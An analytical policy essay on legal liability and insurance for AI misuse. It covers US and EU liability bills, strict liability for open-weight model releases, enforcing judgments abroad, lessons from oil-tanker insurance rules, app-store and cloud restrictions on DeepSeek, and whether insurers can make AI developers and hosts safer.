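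For victims, the bill is more generous than the EU directive about which losses count. The table assumes that they can prove everything else.

| Loss | US negligence law | EU directive | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's stroke | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Hospital's $4m in repairs and lost income | Partly, at best | Not covered | Covered, but the hospital may be unable to sue |
| Patient's $20,000 loss to fraud | Often not covered | Not covered | Covered |

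It is unclear whether the hospital could sue, because the bill defines a claimant as any person, including a corporation, but its section on lawsuits mentions only government lawyers, individuals and groups of individuals.

The U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025) would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. This could help past victims, but it cannot make developers more careful about weights they have already published. The bill is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's summary, *AI LEAD Act*.

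Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced a narrower bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, on 1 October 2026. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), it would amend the main federal law against hacking and create criminal and civil liability. A person who operates an AI agent would be liable if they knew that it would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

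The test could be severe for developers of open models. Most capable coding agents can do some hacking, so the case would depend on whether the developer's precautions were reasonable. If a court accepted refusal training as reasonable, the California developer might escape liability even though the hobbyist easily removed that training. If the court required precautions that survive retraining, few developers could safely publish a capable model. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill has been introduced, but Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, says only that the senators announced it. Its prospects are uncertain because Hawley's support for AI regulation puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

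Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers whose agents cause harm. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* also describes it as a draft. For open-weight models, much depends on whether an agent still counts as the developer's after a stranger has retrained it and told it to attack someone.

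Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill about much larger harms. It would give developers of the most advanced models a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes, and would let the government block the release of unsafe ones. The draft would also override state AI laws. Nobody had published its text by mid-September 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

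The power to block releases would be especially useful for open weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released. But the bill might not apply to many open models. If "most advanced" means close to the best closed models, an open model six months behind could fall below the threshold. If it means a fixed level of ability, open models would eventually reach it. The hospital attack would probably not count as a catastrophe in either case.

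### Should developers be strictly liable for released weights?

Weil favours strict liability for developers of the most advanced AI. American courts already impose it for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Under this rule, victims would not have to prove a defect, and courts would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a field where experts disagree. Weil thinks a developer could plausibly be liable for harm done with a somewhat modified version of its open model.

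Courts would have to extend the existing rule to cover misuse. The American Law Institute's 1977 summary of tort law, which judges often follow, applies this kind of strict liability even when a third person's innocent, negligent or reckless act triggers the harm, but it does not mention deliberate acts. A legislature could settle the matter. In a statement to the US Senate, the Legal Priorities Project, a research group now called the Institute for Law & AI, recommended strict liability for malicious use of published weights and of models stolen from the developer. In both cases the developer can no longer monitor or withdraw the model, but only publication is the developer's choice.

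Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung would use tort law only to supplement regulation. Weil reports that they worry courts will develop the rules too slowly, reckless developers will ignore the legal risk, and strict liability could hold back innovation. Weil's reply to the first concern is that a legislature could announce the liability rules before any harm occurs. That would help developers plan, but a lawsuit would still come only after a dangerous release, which a required test before publication could stop.

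Weil answers concerns about innovation by arguing that strict liability discourages only activities whose risks exceed their benefits. This argument is more convincing for a company that charges for its model than for one that gives it away. Suppose releasing a model would save its users $50 million, cause $10 million in expected harm and earn the developer $2 million. Society would gain $40 million, but a developer that had to pay for the harm would lose $8 million and would not publish. Without liability, the developer would publish even if the expected harm were $80 million.

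Weil would use grants, prizes or tax credits to reward developers for benefits they aren't paid for, instead of letting them avoid paying for harm. In the example, a grant of a little over $8 million would make the release worthwhile. But the government would have to estimate the benefits of each release, and Weil's main objection to regulation is that officials know less about AI than developers do. Weil accepts that sparing developers from liability could be justified if liability would reduce public benefits by more than it reduced risk, and if the government had no better way to reward those benefits. Free releases of useful models may sometimes meet both conditions.

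Defenders of open models also point to marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what criminals could already do. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that studies of open models often failed to measure it. If other models would have enabled $9 million of the $10 million of harm in the example, the release adds only $1 million, and charging the developer the full amount would discourage a valuable release for little gain in safety. The argument is weakest when a developer publishes the first open model with a dangerous ability, because criminals had no equivalent before. A legislature could reserve strict liability for such releases, but somebody would have to test each model against those already available.

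More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged governments not to ban open-weight models, according to 葉. They say such models strengthen defence and transparency, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts this. Both sides have commercial interests at stake. Critics expect liability to have some of the same effects as a ban. The Consumer Choice Center's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Gets AI Policy Wrong* criticises a bill that would let victims sue over defective AI. It predicts that open-source communities would retreat and start-ups would hesitate. Users would then depend more on a few large companies, and researchers would lose models they can inspect and modify.

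Some of these drawbacks are avoidable. A law could exempt small models and non-commercial research, or developers could give researchers access to a dangerous model without publishing its weights. But an exemption based on who publishes a model ignores how dangerous the model is, since a criminal can misuse a university's model as easily as a company's. Restricted access also leaves out most of the small businesses and independent researchers who benefit from open release. As a compromise, the law could presume that a developer was careless unless it proved otherwise. This would spare victims from having to prove carelessness, which is difficult because the developer holds the testing records, without making careful developers pay.

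None of these rules would cover harm caused by the competitive pressure an open release creates, which is one of the effects that worries Weil most. For example, Meta might publish a model that Chinese laboratories learn from, and OpenAI might then hurry to stay ahead, take less care, and release a system that hurts people. Weil concedes that no court could plausibly hold Meta liable for that harm, even if its release made the harm more likely, and suggests that governments may need to regulate open release directly.

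## Can liability reach a developer or host in another country?

Suppose the developer in the hospital example were in Shenzhen instead of California. To get any money, the hospital would have to find a court with power over the company and win a judgment there. It would then have to collect, either from assets the company keeps in that court's country or by persuading a Chinese court to enforce the judgment.

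### Finding a court

American courts can hear any claim against a company based in their own state. They can usually hear a claim against a company based elsewhere only if it deliberately did business in the state and the claim relates to that business. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a British company's metal-cutting machine had injured a worker in New Jersey. The company sold its machines across the United States through an American distributor, but the Supreme Court ruled that the worker could not sue it in New Jersey because it had not aimed its sales at that state. A foreign host that bills customers in New Jersey would be easier to sue there. A developer that only posts weights on a public website could argue that it did not aim them at any particular state.

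EU member states largely set their own rules for suing companies from outside the Union. France, for example, lets a French citizen sue almost anyone in its courts. Such a rule doesn't make the resulting judgment easier to enforce abroad. American courts do not recognise judgments where the court's jurisdiction rested only on the claimant's nationality, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign Judgments*.

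The hospital must also notify the company through official channels, which takes time, because China objects to foreign court papers arriving by post. A company that ignores the lawsuit will probably lose by default, but a Chinese court is likely to refuse to enforce the judgment if the papers were sent outside those channels, according to *Enforcing U.S. Judgments in China*, a guide by the American law firm Harris Sliwoski.

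### Taking a judgment abroad

Courts in the United States, the EU and China all enforce some foreign judgments for damages, on different terms.

| Judgment from | Enforced in the United States? | Enforced in the EU? | Enforced in China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | – | Depends on the member state | Sometimes, without punitive damages |
| EU member state | Usually | Yes | By treaty for ten member states, sometimes for others |
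| China | Often | Depends on the member state | – |

Most American states presume that a final foreign judgment for money is valid unless the defendant shows a serious defect, such as fraud or lack of notice. In 2022 a New York appeals court rejected the argument that China's legal system is too unfair for any of its judgments to be recognized, according to China Justice Observer's *Blanket Non-recognition of Chinese Judgments on Systemic Due Process Ground* (2023). But American courts generally do not enforce foreign fines, which gives liability one advantage over a conduct rule. An American court might make a California company pay damages to a German patient but would not normally collect a German regulator's fine.

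Chinese courts used to refuse to enforce nearly all judgments from countries that had no treaty with China, unless those countries' courts had already enforced a Chinese judgment. Now they often ask only whether the other country's law would allow a Chinese judgment to be enforced, according to Clyde & Co's *Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Court Judgments* (2025). The Shanghai High People's Court recently upheld the recognition of a Delaware judgment for more than $44 million in a securities fraud case. The winners still had to collect the money after proceedings that began in 2019 and took seven years, according to Han Kun Law Offices, which represented them.

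It is hard to tell how common such successes are. China's Supreme People's Court reported that Chinese courts recognised and enforced 972 foreign judgments in 2025, according to JT&N's *JTN China Dispute Resolution Newsletter* (2026). But a list of all known cases between China and other countries, in both directions, has only 120 entries, some of them refusals (Conflict of Laws' *List of China's Cases on Recognition of Foreign Judgments [2025 Update]* (2026)). The list leaves out divorces, which probably explain much of the difference.

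Cost rules out many claims. Harris Sliwoski reports that preparing the documents alone often costs more than $50,000, and that a judgment for less than $1 million is rarely worth taking to China. The hospital in the earlier example would probably give up if it had won only the $600,000 share of its loss. Chinese courts can also refuse to enforce a judgment that would harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest. They seldom do so in commercial cases, but might refuse to enforce a large award against a leading Chinese AI developer.

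The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention is supposed to make enforcement abroad more predictable, but few countries have joined. Verdragenbank's *Convention on the recognition and enforcement of foreign judgments*, a Dutch government treaty record, lists it as in force for the EU (except Denmark), Britain, Albania, Andorra, Montenegro, Ukraine and Uruguay. The United States signed in 2022 but has not ratified it, and China has not signed.

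Even between members, the convention would often fail victims of AI misuse. The main provision for harm outside a contract in HCCH's *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019) covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, which excludes stolen money. The act that directly caused the harm must also have taken place in the country whose court gave the judgment. If a British developer publishes a model that an attacker uses against a German hospital, a German judgment against the developer probably would not qualify under this provision, because the developer acted in Britain. The judgment could qualify in other ways, for example if the developer had argued its case in Germany without objecting to the court's jurisdiction. Otherwise the hospital would do better to sue in Britain.

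The convention also lets courts refuse damages that exceed the actual loss. Chinese courts have refused to enforce punitive damages, and Germany's highest civil court did the same in 1992. Multiplying damages to make up for cases in which nobody sues, or raising them after a near miss as Weil proposes, would therefore do little to deter a company whose assets are all abroad. Weil thinks a treaty under which the United States and China enforced each other's liability judgments would help a great deal, but doubts it is feasible.

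### Proof of cover before entry

Governments have managed to avoid most of these problems with oil tankers. A tanker's owner may be a foreign company whose only asset is the ship, and the ship may be worthless after an accident. So before the ship arrives, governments check that money is available.

Under the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, passed after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, a tanker needs a certificate of financial responsibility to use American ports. The owner usually gets one by finding a guarantor, which promises to pay for a spill up to a limit. For a large tanker, the limit was originally $1,200 per gross ton (a measure of a ship's size), or $120 million for a ship of 100,000 gross tons. The government and other claimants can demand this money directly from the guarantor, so they do not have to pursue the owner abroad. The owner can owe more than the guarantor, and its liability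 is unlimited if it was grossly negligent.

Most other coastal countries use an international civil liability convention from 1969, since revised. It requires ships carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo to have insurance. Member countries must demand proof of insurance from every such ship that uses their ports, whatever flag it flies. Victims can sue where the damage happened, other members must enforce the judgment, and the insurer has money to pay it.

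Insurers at first refused to support the American scheme. Most large ships get their liability cover from protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, mutual insurers owned by shipowners. The clubs already gave guarantees under the international convention but feared that American courts would make guarantors pay without limit. Many in the industry warned that, without the clubs, ships would stop trading with the United States. In *Financial Responsibility for Water Pollution (Vessels)* (1994), the US Coast Guard dismissed the clubs' fear as unsubstantiated and said that other guarantors would come forward. It began issuing the new certificates that December.

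New companies in Bermuda took the business. Within two years, one called First Line had issued 1,636 guarantees, 644 of them for tankers, according to The Royal Gazette. Its rival Shoreline had issued 1,928 by the end of 1996. Shipowners kept their club insurance, so the new guarantors mainly took on the risk that the clubs would not pay. UK P&I Club's *US Oil Pollution* (1998), a circular to its members, reports that the managers of three clubs helped set up another guarantor in 1996. A government should therefore be sceptical when insurers say that requiring cover will close a valuable market. But the Bermuda companies could rely on insurance that had existed for decades, which guarantors for AI companies would not have.

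### Did the tanker rules reduce spills?

Homan and Steiner (2008), in *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills*, studied spills from tankers and barges in American waters from 1976 to 2004, adjusting for the amount of oil shipped, oil prices, and the number and size of tankers. They estimate that the act's measures other than double hulls reduced spills of more than 10,000 gallons by about 63%. Their estimate for all spills above 1,000 gallons implies a fall of about 45%. Double hulls, which the act phased in from 1995, seem to have reduced spills further.

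A committee of the National Academies had reached a similar view in 1998. It noted that spills fell between 1991 and 1995, before the double-hull requirement could have had much effect. It attributed the drop partly to higher liability and shipowners' greater awareness of what a spill could cost, but also to better inspections by ports and by the companies that hire tankers.

Neither study can separate the effect of the certificates from that of the other changes. Homan and Steiner's 63% figure covers liability, inspections and audits together, and because they had no comparison group, it may also reflect shock at what Exxon had to pay. Spills also fell in the rest of the world. *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025*, from the spill advisory organisation ITOPF, counts 358 tanker spills of 7 tonnes or more in the 1990s, 181 in the 2000s and 63 in the 2010s. The evidence supports the rules as a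 package, but nobody has measured how much of the improvement came from making ships prove they could pay.

### The shadow fleet

Since 2022, many tankers have left this system to carry Russian oil despite Western sanctions. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) estimates that this shadow fleet has about 1,000 ships, or 15% to 20% of the world's tankers. Many are decades old, with hidden owners, untraceable insurance, and flags from countries that barely inspect them.

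One of these ships, the *Caroline Bezengi*, left the Russian port of Novorossiysk in May 2026 with about 800,000 barrels of crude oil for India. An explosion off Yemen flooded the engine room in June, the crew abandoned ship, and three weeks later the ship ran aground on an island off Oman (FleetLeaks' *Shadow Fleet's Dark Legacy* (2026)). By August the oil slick covered almost 400 square kilometres (AlaaElDin, Saul and Abnett's *Oman Says Spill From Grounded Shadow Oil Tanker Covers 400 Square Kilometers* (2026)). Estimates of the clean-up cost range from $200 million to $500 million. The registered owner had already dissolved, and by September no insurer had come forward.

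Checking certificates in Omani ports could not have prevented this, because the ship was not heading for Oman. A country can demand proof of cover only from ships that want to enter its ports, but other ships can still pollute its coast. Genuine insurance would not necessarily have paid either. Some security sources suspect that a mine caused the explosion, though nobody has confirmed it. The international convention exempts an owner from liability when someone else's deliberate act was the sole cause of the damage. An international fund, financed by companies that receive oil by sea, can compensate some victims when an owner cannot pay, but this moves the cost to companies that did nothing wrong.

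Sanctions gave ships in the shadow fleets a reason to leave the insured system, and buyers in other countries were still willing to use them. In September 2026 the Consultative Shipping Group, an association of maritime governments, described uninsured shadow fleets as a permanent feature of shipping (Rosanes, 2026, *Shipping's two-tier system is now a structural risk, nations warn*).

### Giving victims someone to sue in Europe

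The EU could set conditions for foreign AI companies that want European customers, much as the US does for tankers that want to use its ports. It already requires some foreign suppliers to appoint a local representative who can be held responsible, but it does not require them to prove that anyone can pay damages.

Under the new product liability directive, someone harmed by a defective product from outside the EU can claim from its importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU with written authority to act for the manufacturer. If neither exists, the victim can claim from a fulfilment provider, which stores, packs or dispatches goods for other companies. An online marketplace can also be liable if it makes a product look like its own and does not promptly name a responsible supplier in the EU.

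These rules work better for physical goods than for AI. When a customer in Madrid uses a website run from Shenzhen, there may be no importer, and there is no warehouse. Unless the company has appointed a representative, the customer may have nobody in Europe to sue. A European business that builds its own product on the foreign model can be liable as a manufacturer, but an attacker can use the model without going through such a business.

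The EU's AI Act requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative there before offering a general-purpose model on the European market. The representative keeps the model's technical documents and answers regulators' questions. Since the directive defines a representative broadly, victims could probably claim compensation from this one too. But the AI Act does not require the representative to have capital or insurance, so it might be unable to pay.

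| | Tanker using a US port | Product imported into the EU | Foreign general-purpose model in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom can victims claim from locally? | The guarantor | The importer or representative | Probably the representative |
| Must that party prove it can pay? | Yes, up to a limit | No | No |
| Where can officials stop the supply? | At the port | At customs or in shops | At websites, app stores and clouds |

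Models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights are exempt from the duty to appoint a representative, unless they pose "systemic risk". The act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common way to estimate that number is to multiply six by the number of parameters the model uses at once and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. For DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese open-weight model behind R1, this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is about a third of the threshold. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but until it does, the developer of a model like DeepSeek-V3 may not need a representative.

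A legislature could bring the AI rules closer to the tanker rules by requiring the representative of any high-risk foreign service to carry insurance or post a bond. Victims could then claim in their own courts, with the insurance or bond available to pay them. As with offshore crypto exchanges, the threat of losing customers would give large companies a reason to comply.

### What happened when countries restricted DeepSeek

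A condition of market access works only if the government can keep out companies that ignore it. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what it did with users' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, and the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

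South Korea got more cooperation from DeepSeek, which appointed a local representative and, in February 2025, suspended new downloads of its app at the privacy regulator's request. Existing users could keep using the app, and the website stayed open. The app returned to the stores in late April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content and left them to decide whether to remove it. Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government devices, which is easier to enforce because a government controls its own equipment.

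All these measures were about privacy and data security, so they provide little evidence about whether blocking reduces misuse. They do show that a foreign AI company may make concessions to stay in app stores. But removing the app would have done little to stop people from using the model, because R1's weights were already public and by the end of January both Microsoft and Amazon were offering the model from their own clouds. Their hosting mostly solved the privacy problem, because the data no longer went to DeepSeek, but it also gave people another way to use the model.

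Payment firms may be a better point of control for paid services. In 2011 Kirill Levchenko and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam emails and found that three banks handled the payments for 95% of them. If underground AI services depended on so few banks, cutting off payments could badly hurt those services. Sellers that accept cryptocurrency would be harder to stop.

A government could also forbid domestic cloud providers to run a foreign model unless its developer had insurance or had posted a bond. The rule would be easy to enforce when the provider offers the model as a service, as Microsoft and Amazon have done. But when a customer rents a machine and installs the model on it, the provider often can't tell which model is running without inspecting the customer's work.

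### What blocking misses and what it costs

Restrictions on apps, payments and clouds do not affect weights that people already have on their own computers, and they can get new copies through file-sharing networks or foreign websites. Even when nobody can download the model, a block stops only people in the victim's country from using the service, and the attacker may live somewhere else. A French block on a Chinese service does not hinder an attacker in Brazil who uses that service against a French hospital.

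People inside the country can often get round a block too. When Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT in Italy in spring 2023, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers there with those elsewhere in Europe. They found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for evading internet restrictions rose. OpenAI restored the service about a month later, after making changes the authority had asked for. The suspension therefore gave the authority bargaining power, but it mainly delayed access rather than preventing it, and it interrupted lawful users' work.

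Suppose a million residents use a foreign coding assistant, and each would lose $20 a year by switching to the next best. Blocking it would cost them $20 million a year. If criminals use the assistant to do $50 million of damage in the country each year, the block is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 40% of that damage. If attackers abroad cause three-quarters of the damage, the block can prevent at most 25%, even if no resident gets round it. Threatening a block could still be worthwhile if it persuaded the company to screen its customers everywhere.

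Requiring cover can also drive out useful small companies, as asset requirements do. A foreign service that earns $50,000 a year in Belgium will not spend $100,000 on a representative and insurance to stay there, however safe it is. Other governments may see the requirement as protectionism and retaliate, especially if domestic competitors do not have to meet it. A government can reduce both problems by setting the same terms for domestic and foreign companies and exempting services with few customers or little ability to do harm. The exemption would leave some small foreign hosts uninsured.

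## Will insurers cover AI misuse and make their customers safer?

An insurance mandate works only if insurers are willing to sell the cover. Until recently, many American businesses had cover for AI losses without asking for it, because their ordinary policies did not mention AI. The most important of these policies is commercial general liability insurance, the standard policy for injuries and property damage a business causes. Lyons (2026) writes in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers call this unplanned protection "silent AI" and are starting to withdraw it.

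In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the policy wording most American insurers build on, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes what each one excludes. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage caused by a company's products or finished work.

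All three exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and ISO's summary doesn't limit them to AI that the policyholder uses. If a criminal's AI agent tampered with a factory's controls and injured a visitor, the factory's insurer might try to refuse the claim. Some insurers have written even broader terms. W.R. Berkley's exclusion covers "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because the plaintiff alleges that AI was used.

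Nobody seems to know how many policies now contain an AI exclusion. Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that a review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026. But each record is presumably one insurer's form in one state, so the total doesn't show how many policies are affected. Sixty insurers filing in forty states each would produce 2,400 records. More than sixty insurers have filed for exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank CSIS. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to, and AIG, which has approval, says it has no current plans to use one.

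### What companies can still buy

Specialist insurers have begun to fill the gap. Munich Re pays when an AI system performs below an agreed standard, such as a maximum error rate. Armilla covers inaccurate output and breaches of regulations, up to $25 million per customer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) insures AI agents for up to $50 million. Testudo, which launched its product in January 2026, covers lawsuits over generative AI. In December the cyber insurer Coalition added terms that expressly confirm cover for some AI losses (Insurance Journal's *Coalition Unveils New Affirmative AI Coverage Endorsements* (2026)).

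Most of these products seem designed to cover AI mistakes rather than crimes that strangers commit with AI. Depending on its exact terms, a policy like Testudo's might pay if a hospital sued a host over a customer's attack. Cover can be narrow. An older AXA XL product insures companies that develop or run their own generative models, against risks such as tampering with training data, but not companies that use somebody else's service.

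The largest developers can buy more, though not enough for the claims they face. OpenAI has reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. According to Sellers's *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026), insurance did not cover all of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares, the company also warns that one insurer, or the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident (EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026)). Companies list as many risks as they can identify in such filings, so this warning is not a forecast. But Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has also said that insurers do not yet have enough capacity for developers of the most advanced models.

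Developers pass much of the remaining risk to their business customers. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees from the previous twelve months. This limit binds the customer, but not a hospital that never signed the contract. If a company pays OpenAI $200,000 a year, sells access to the model, and has to pay a hospital $600,000 after an attack, it could recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI. If it had downloaded an open-weight model for free, it would probably recover nothing, since open licences usually disclaim liability.

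### Why insurers fear a shared model

Insurers can pay large claims because their customers rarely all have losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay $10 million a year, and if the losses are independent, it will hardly ever pay more than $20 million. If instead all the companies use the same AI model, which has a 1% chance of failing each year, and each loses $1 million only when it fails, the average is still $10 million a year. But each year the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion.

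Misuse can follow the same pattern. A trick that gets past one model's safeguards may work on every host that runs the model, and an attacker with many AI agents can use one flaw in common software to attack thousands of businesses. Defenders also have less time to respond. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re estimates that the time between a software flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026.

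CSIS argues that this makes AI harder to insure than ordinary hacking, because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software. CSIS probably overstates the difference, since cyber insurers have long worried that an attack on Windows or a large cloud provider could hit many customers at once. They responded by limiting how much cover they sell and excluding some of the worst events, and AI insurers may well do the same.

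### The record of cyber insurance

Governments once hoped that insurers would make companies safer from hackers by learning from claims which defences worked and charging less to customers who used them. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to help the cyber insurance market grow. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that the market grew but the safety benefits mostly did not follow.

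One reason was poor data. The law generally required companies to report thefts of personal information but not other attacks, so most didn't disclose the others. Attackers also changed their methods, which made it hard to predict new claims from old ones. In 2019 and 2020, ransomware claims rose so sharply and unexpectedly that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires, but a company can answer every question honestly and still be insecure. For example, it may use multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, but have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. A thorough inspection would catch this, but an insurer that insists on one may lose the customer to a competitor that doesn't. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and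 industry, so customers get no discount for better security.

Insurers have sometimes protected customers from lawsuits in ways that made it harder to learn from attacks. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how insurers supply lawyers to oversee the investigation after an attack. Those lawyers may not want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because a plaintiff could use the record in court. The insurer then lacks the information it needs to work out which safeguards prevent claims. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to behave similarly, perhaps by demanding safeguards that look good in a lawsuit but do little to prevent harm.

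This evidence shows that cyber insurers did a poor job of rewarding security, but it does not show how secure their customers would have been without insurance. There are also signs that insurers did some good. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits them with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many insurers require it, but doubt that insurers know which of their requirements matter most. CSIS says early on that underwriters' demands determined what corporate security looked like in practice, but later accepts that those demands were shallow and poorly enforced.

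AI misuse would make the data problem worse, because after an attack the victim and the insurer may never find out whether the attacker used AI. Schwarcz and Wolff are more hopeful about harms that are frequent and easy to see, such as crashes involving self-driving cars. Two other law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI are exaggerated. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and expect a separate AI market to develop as the cyber market did. They may be right, but the cyber market's history suggests that an insurance market can grow without making anyone safer.

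### The CSIS proposals

CSIS proposes that governments build early what cyber insurers never had. The nonprofit Fathom funded the research and also developed the idea of licensed private verifiers, which one of the four proposals is based on.

The first proposal is a national database of AI incidents. Companies could report problems voluntarily and anonymously, with some protection from penalties, as American pilots do when they report near misses. Reporting would be compulsory for severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. CSIS says that AI incidents are safer to share than cyber incidents, since a report that an AI system invented a medical code is of no use to an attacker. This holds for mistakes, but an account of how somebody got a model to write malware could help the next criminal, so reports of misuse would need restricted access. Hosts would have to supply many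 of these reports, because victims often cannot tell which model the attacker used.

Second, state insurance regulators would form a working group to recommend how broad AI exclusions should be, identify which losses businesses can no longer insure, and set a deadline for insurers to say whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, imposed a similar rule for cyber losses from 2020. The deadline would probably lead to more exclusions at first, but a business that knows it has no cover can look for some. Otherwise, businesses find out in court, as Meta did in February 2026, when a Delaware judge ruled that more than twenty of its insurers did not have to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction.

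The third proposal is a federal backstop for the largest losses, which Congress would prepare now but not put in place until better data exist. The fourth is to license the private verifiers, who would check AI systems against agreed standards and give insurers information that questionnaires miss.

### Making developers buy cover

None of these proposals would require an AI company to buy insurance. Trout, who works for AIUC, thinks a mandate could reduce harm if governments designed it carefully. Trout first considers what makes companies careless before they have insurance. Leading AI developers are racing for market share, and they may underinvest in safety research because competitors can benefit from the results without paying. Each also has too little reason to consider how badly its own disaster would hurt the whole industry's reputation, and founders of young companies tend to be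 overconfident. Trout finds that a lack of money is not the main problem among these developers.

Trout thinks insurers have less to correct when a product harms its buyers, because customers already punish the seller by leaving. Insurers have more to correct when the harm is catastrophic and the victims are outsiders. Serious misuse fits that description, since its victims are usually not the host's customers.

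The second step is to ask whether insurers would overcome moral hazard. Trout thinks this depends on the type of risk, the policyholders, the insurer and the structure of the market, and uses these four factors to compare two kinds of mandate.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many AI companies | A few major developers |
| For what | Routine accidents | Catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude |
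| From whom | Any insurer, or one the company owns | A specialised insurer, ideally a mutual |

Trout prefers the narrow mandate. Existing policies probably still cover most routine accidents, though the new exclusions could change that, but nearly all exclude warlike acts and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout would also ban pure captives, which are insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up their own. If a developer's captive pays for a disaster, the developer is in effect paying for it itself, and no outsider has had a reason to inspect its work.

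A single mutual would avoid one problem that Schwarcz and Wolff describe, since no laxer insurer could take its customers. Because members share one another's losses, each would also want the others to be careful. But a mutual with five members would have very few claims to learn from, and the members might not want rivals to examine their unreleased models. Members could also set membership standards that keep new competitors out.

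Weil has proposed that the required cover rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. For example, a developer might need $20 million of cover for a model that can write simple malware and $1 billion for one that can break into a corporate network unaided. This would spare developers of weak models most of the cost. But developers would have a reason to make their models look less capable, so an independent party would have to test them. Specialist insurers' limits also stop at about $50 million, so a $1 billion requirement would currently amount to a ban for most companies. A legislature might want to ban the most dangerous models, but it should then do so openly instead of leaving the decision to insurers.

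Either kind of mandate works only if developers can be held liable. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to a California working group whose draft report had suggested that insurance alone could make AI companies bear the costs they cause. If courts would dismiss the hospital's claim against a developer, an insurer can sell that developer a $1 billion policy cheaply and has no reason to ask about its safeguards. A mandate would therefore have the least effect on developers whose liability is most doubtful, such as those of open-weight models.

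### Certification in exchange for protection

Some legislators would offer developers less liability in return for inspection. California's SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would license private bodies to certify AI systems and protect certified developers from some lawsuits, much as Ball has proposed. Ohio's House Bill 628 would create a presumption that a company is not liable for the kinds of harm a licensed body had checked. A victim could overcome this only with clear and convincing evidence that the company committed intentional misconduct, lied to the verifier, or concealed serious risks it discovered later. A host that became careless after certification might therefore owe the hospital nothing.

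Connecticut has enacted a milder version. From July 2027 the state may license up to five verifiers in a pilot programme. Companies can choose whether to take part, and courts will give a verification some weight as evidence.

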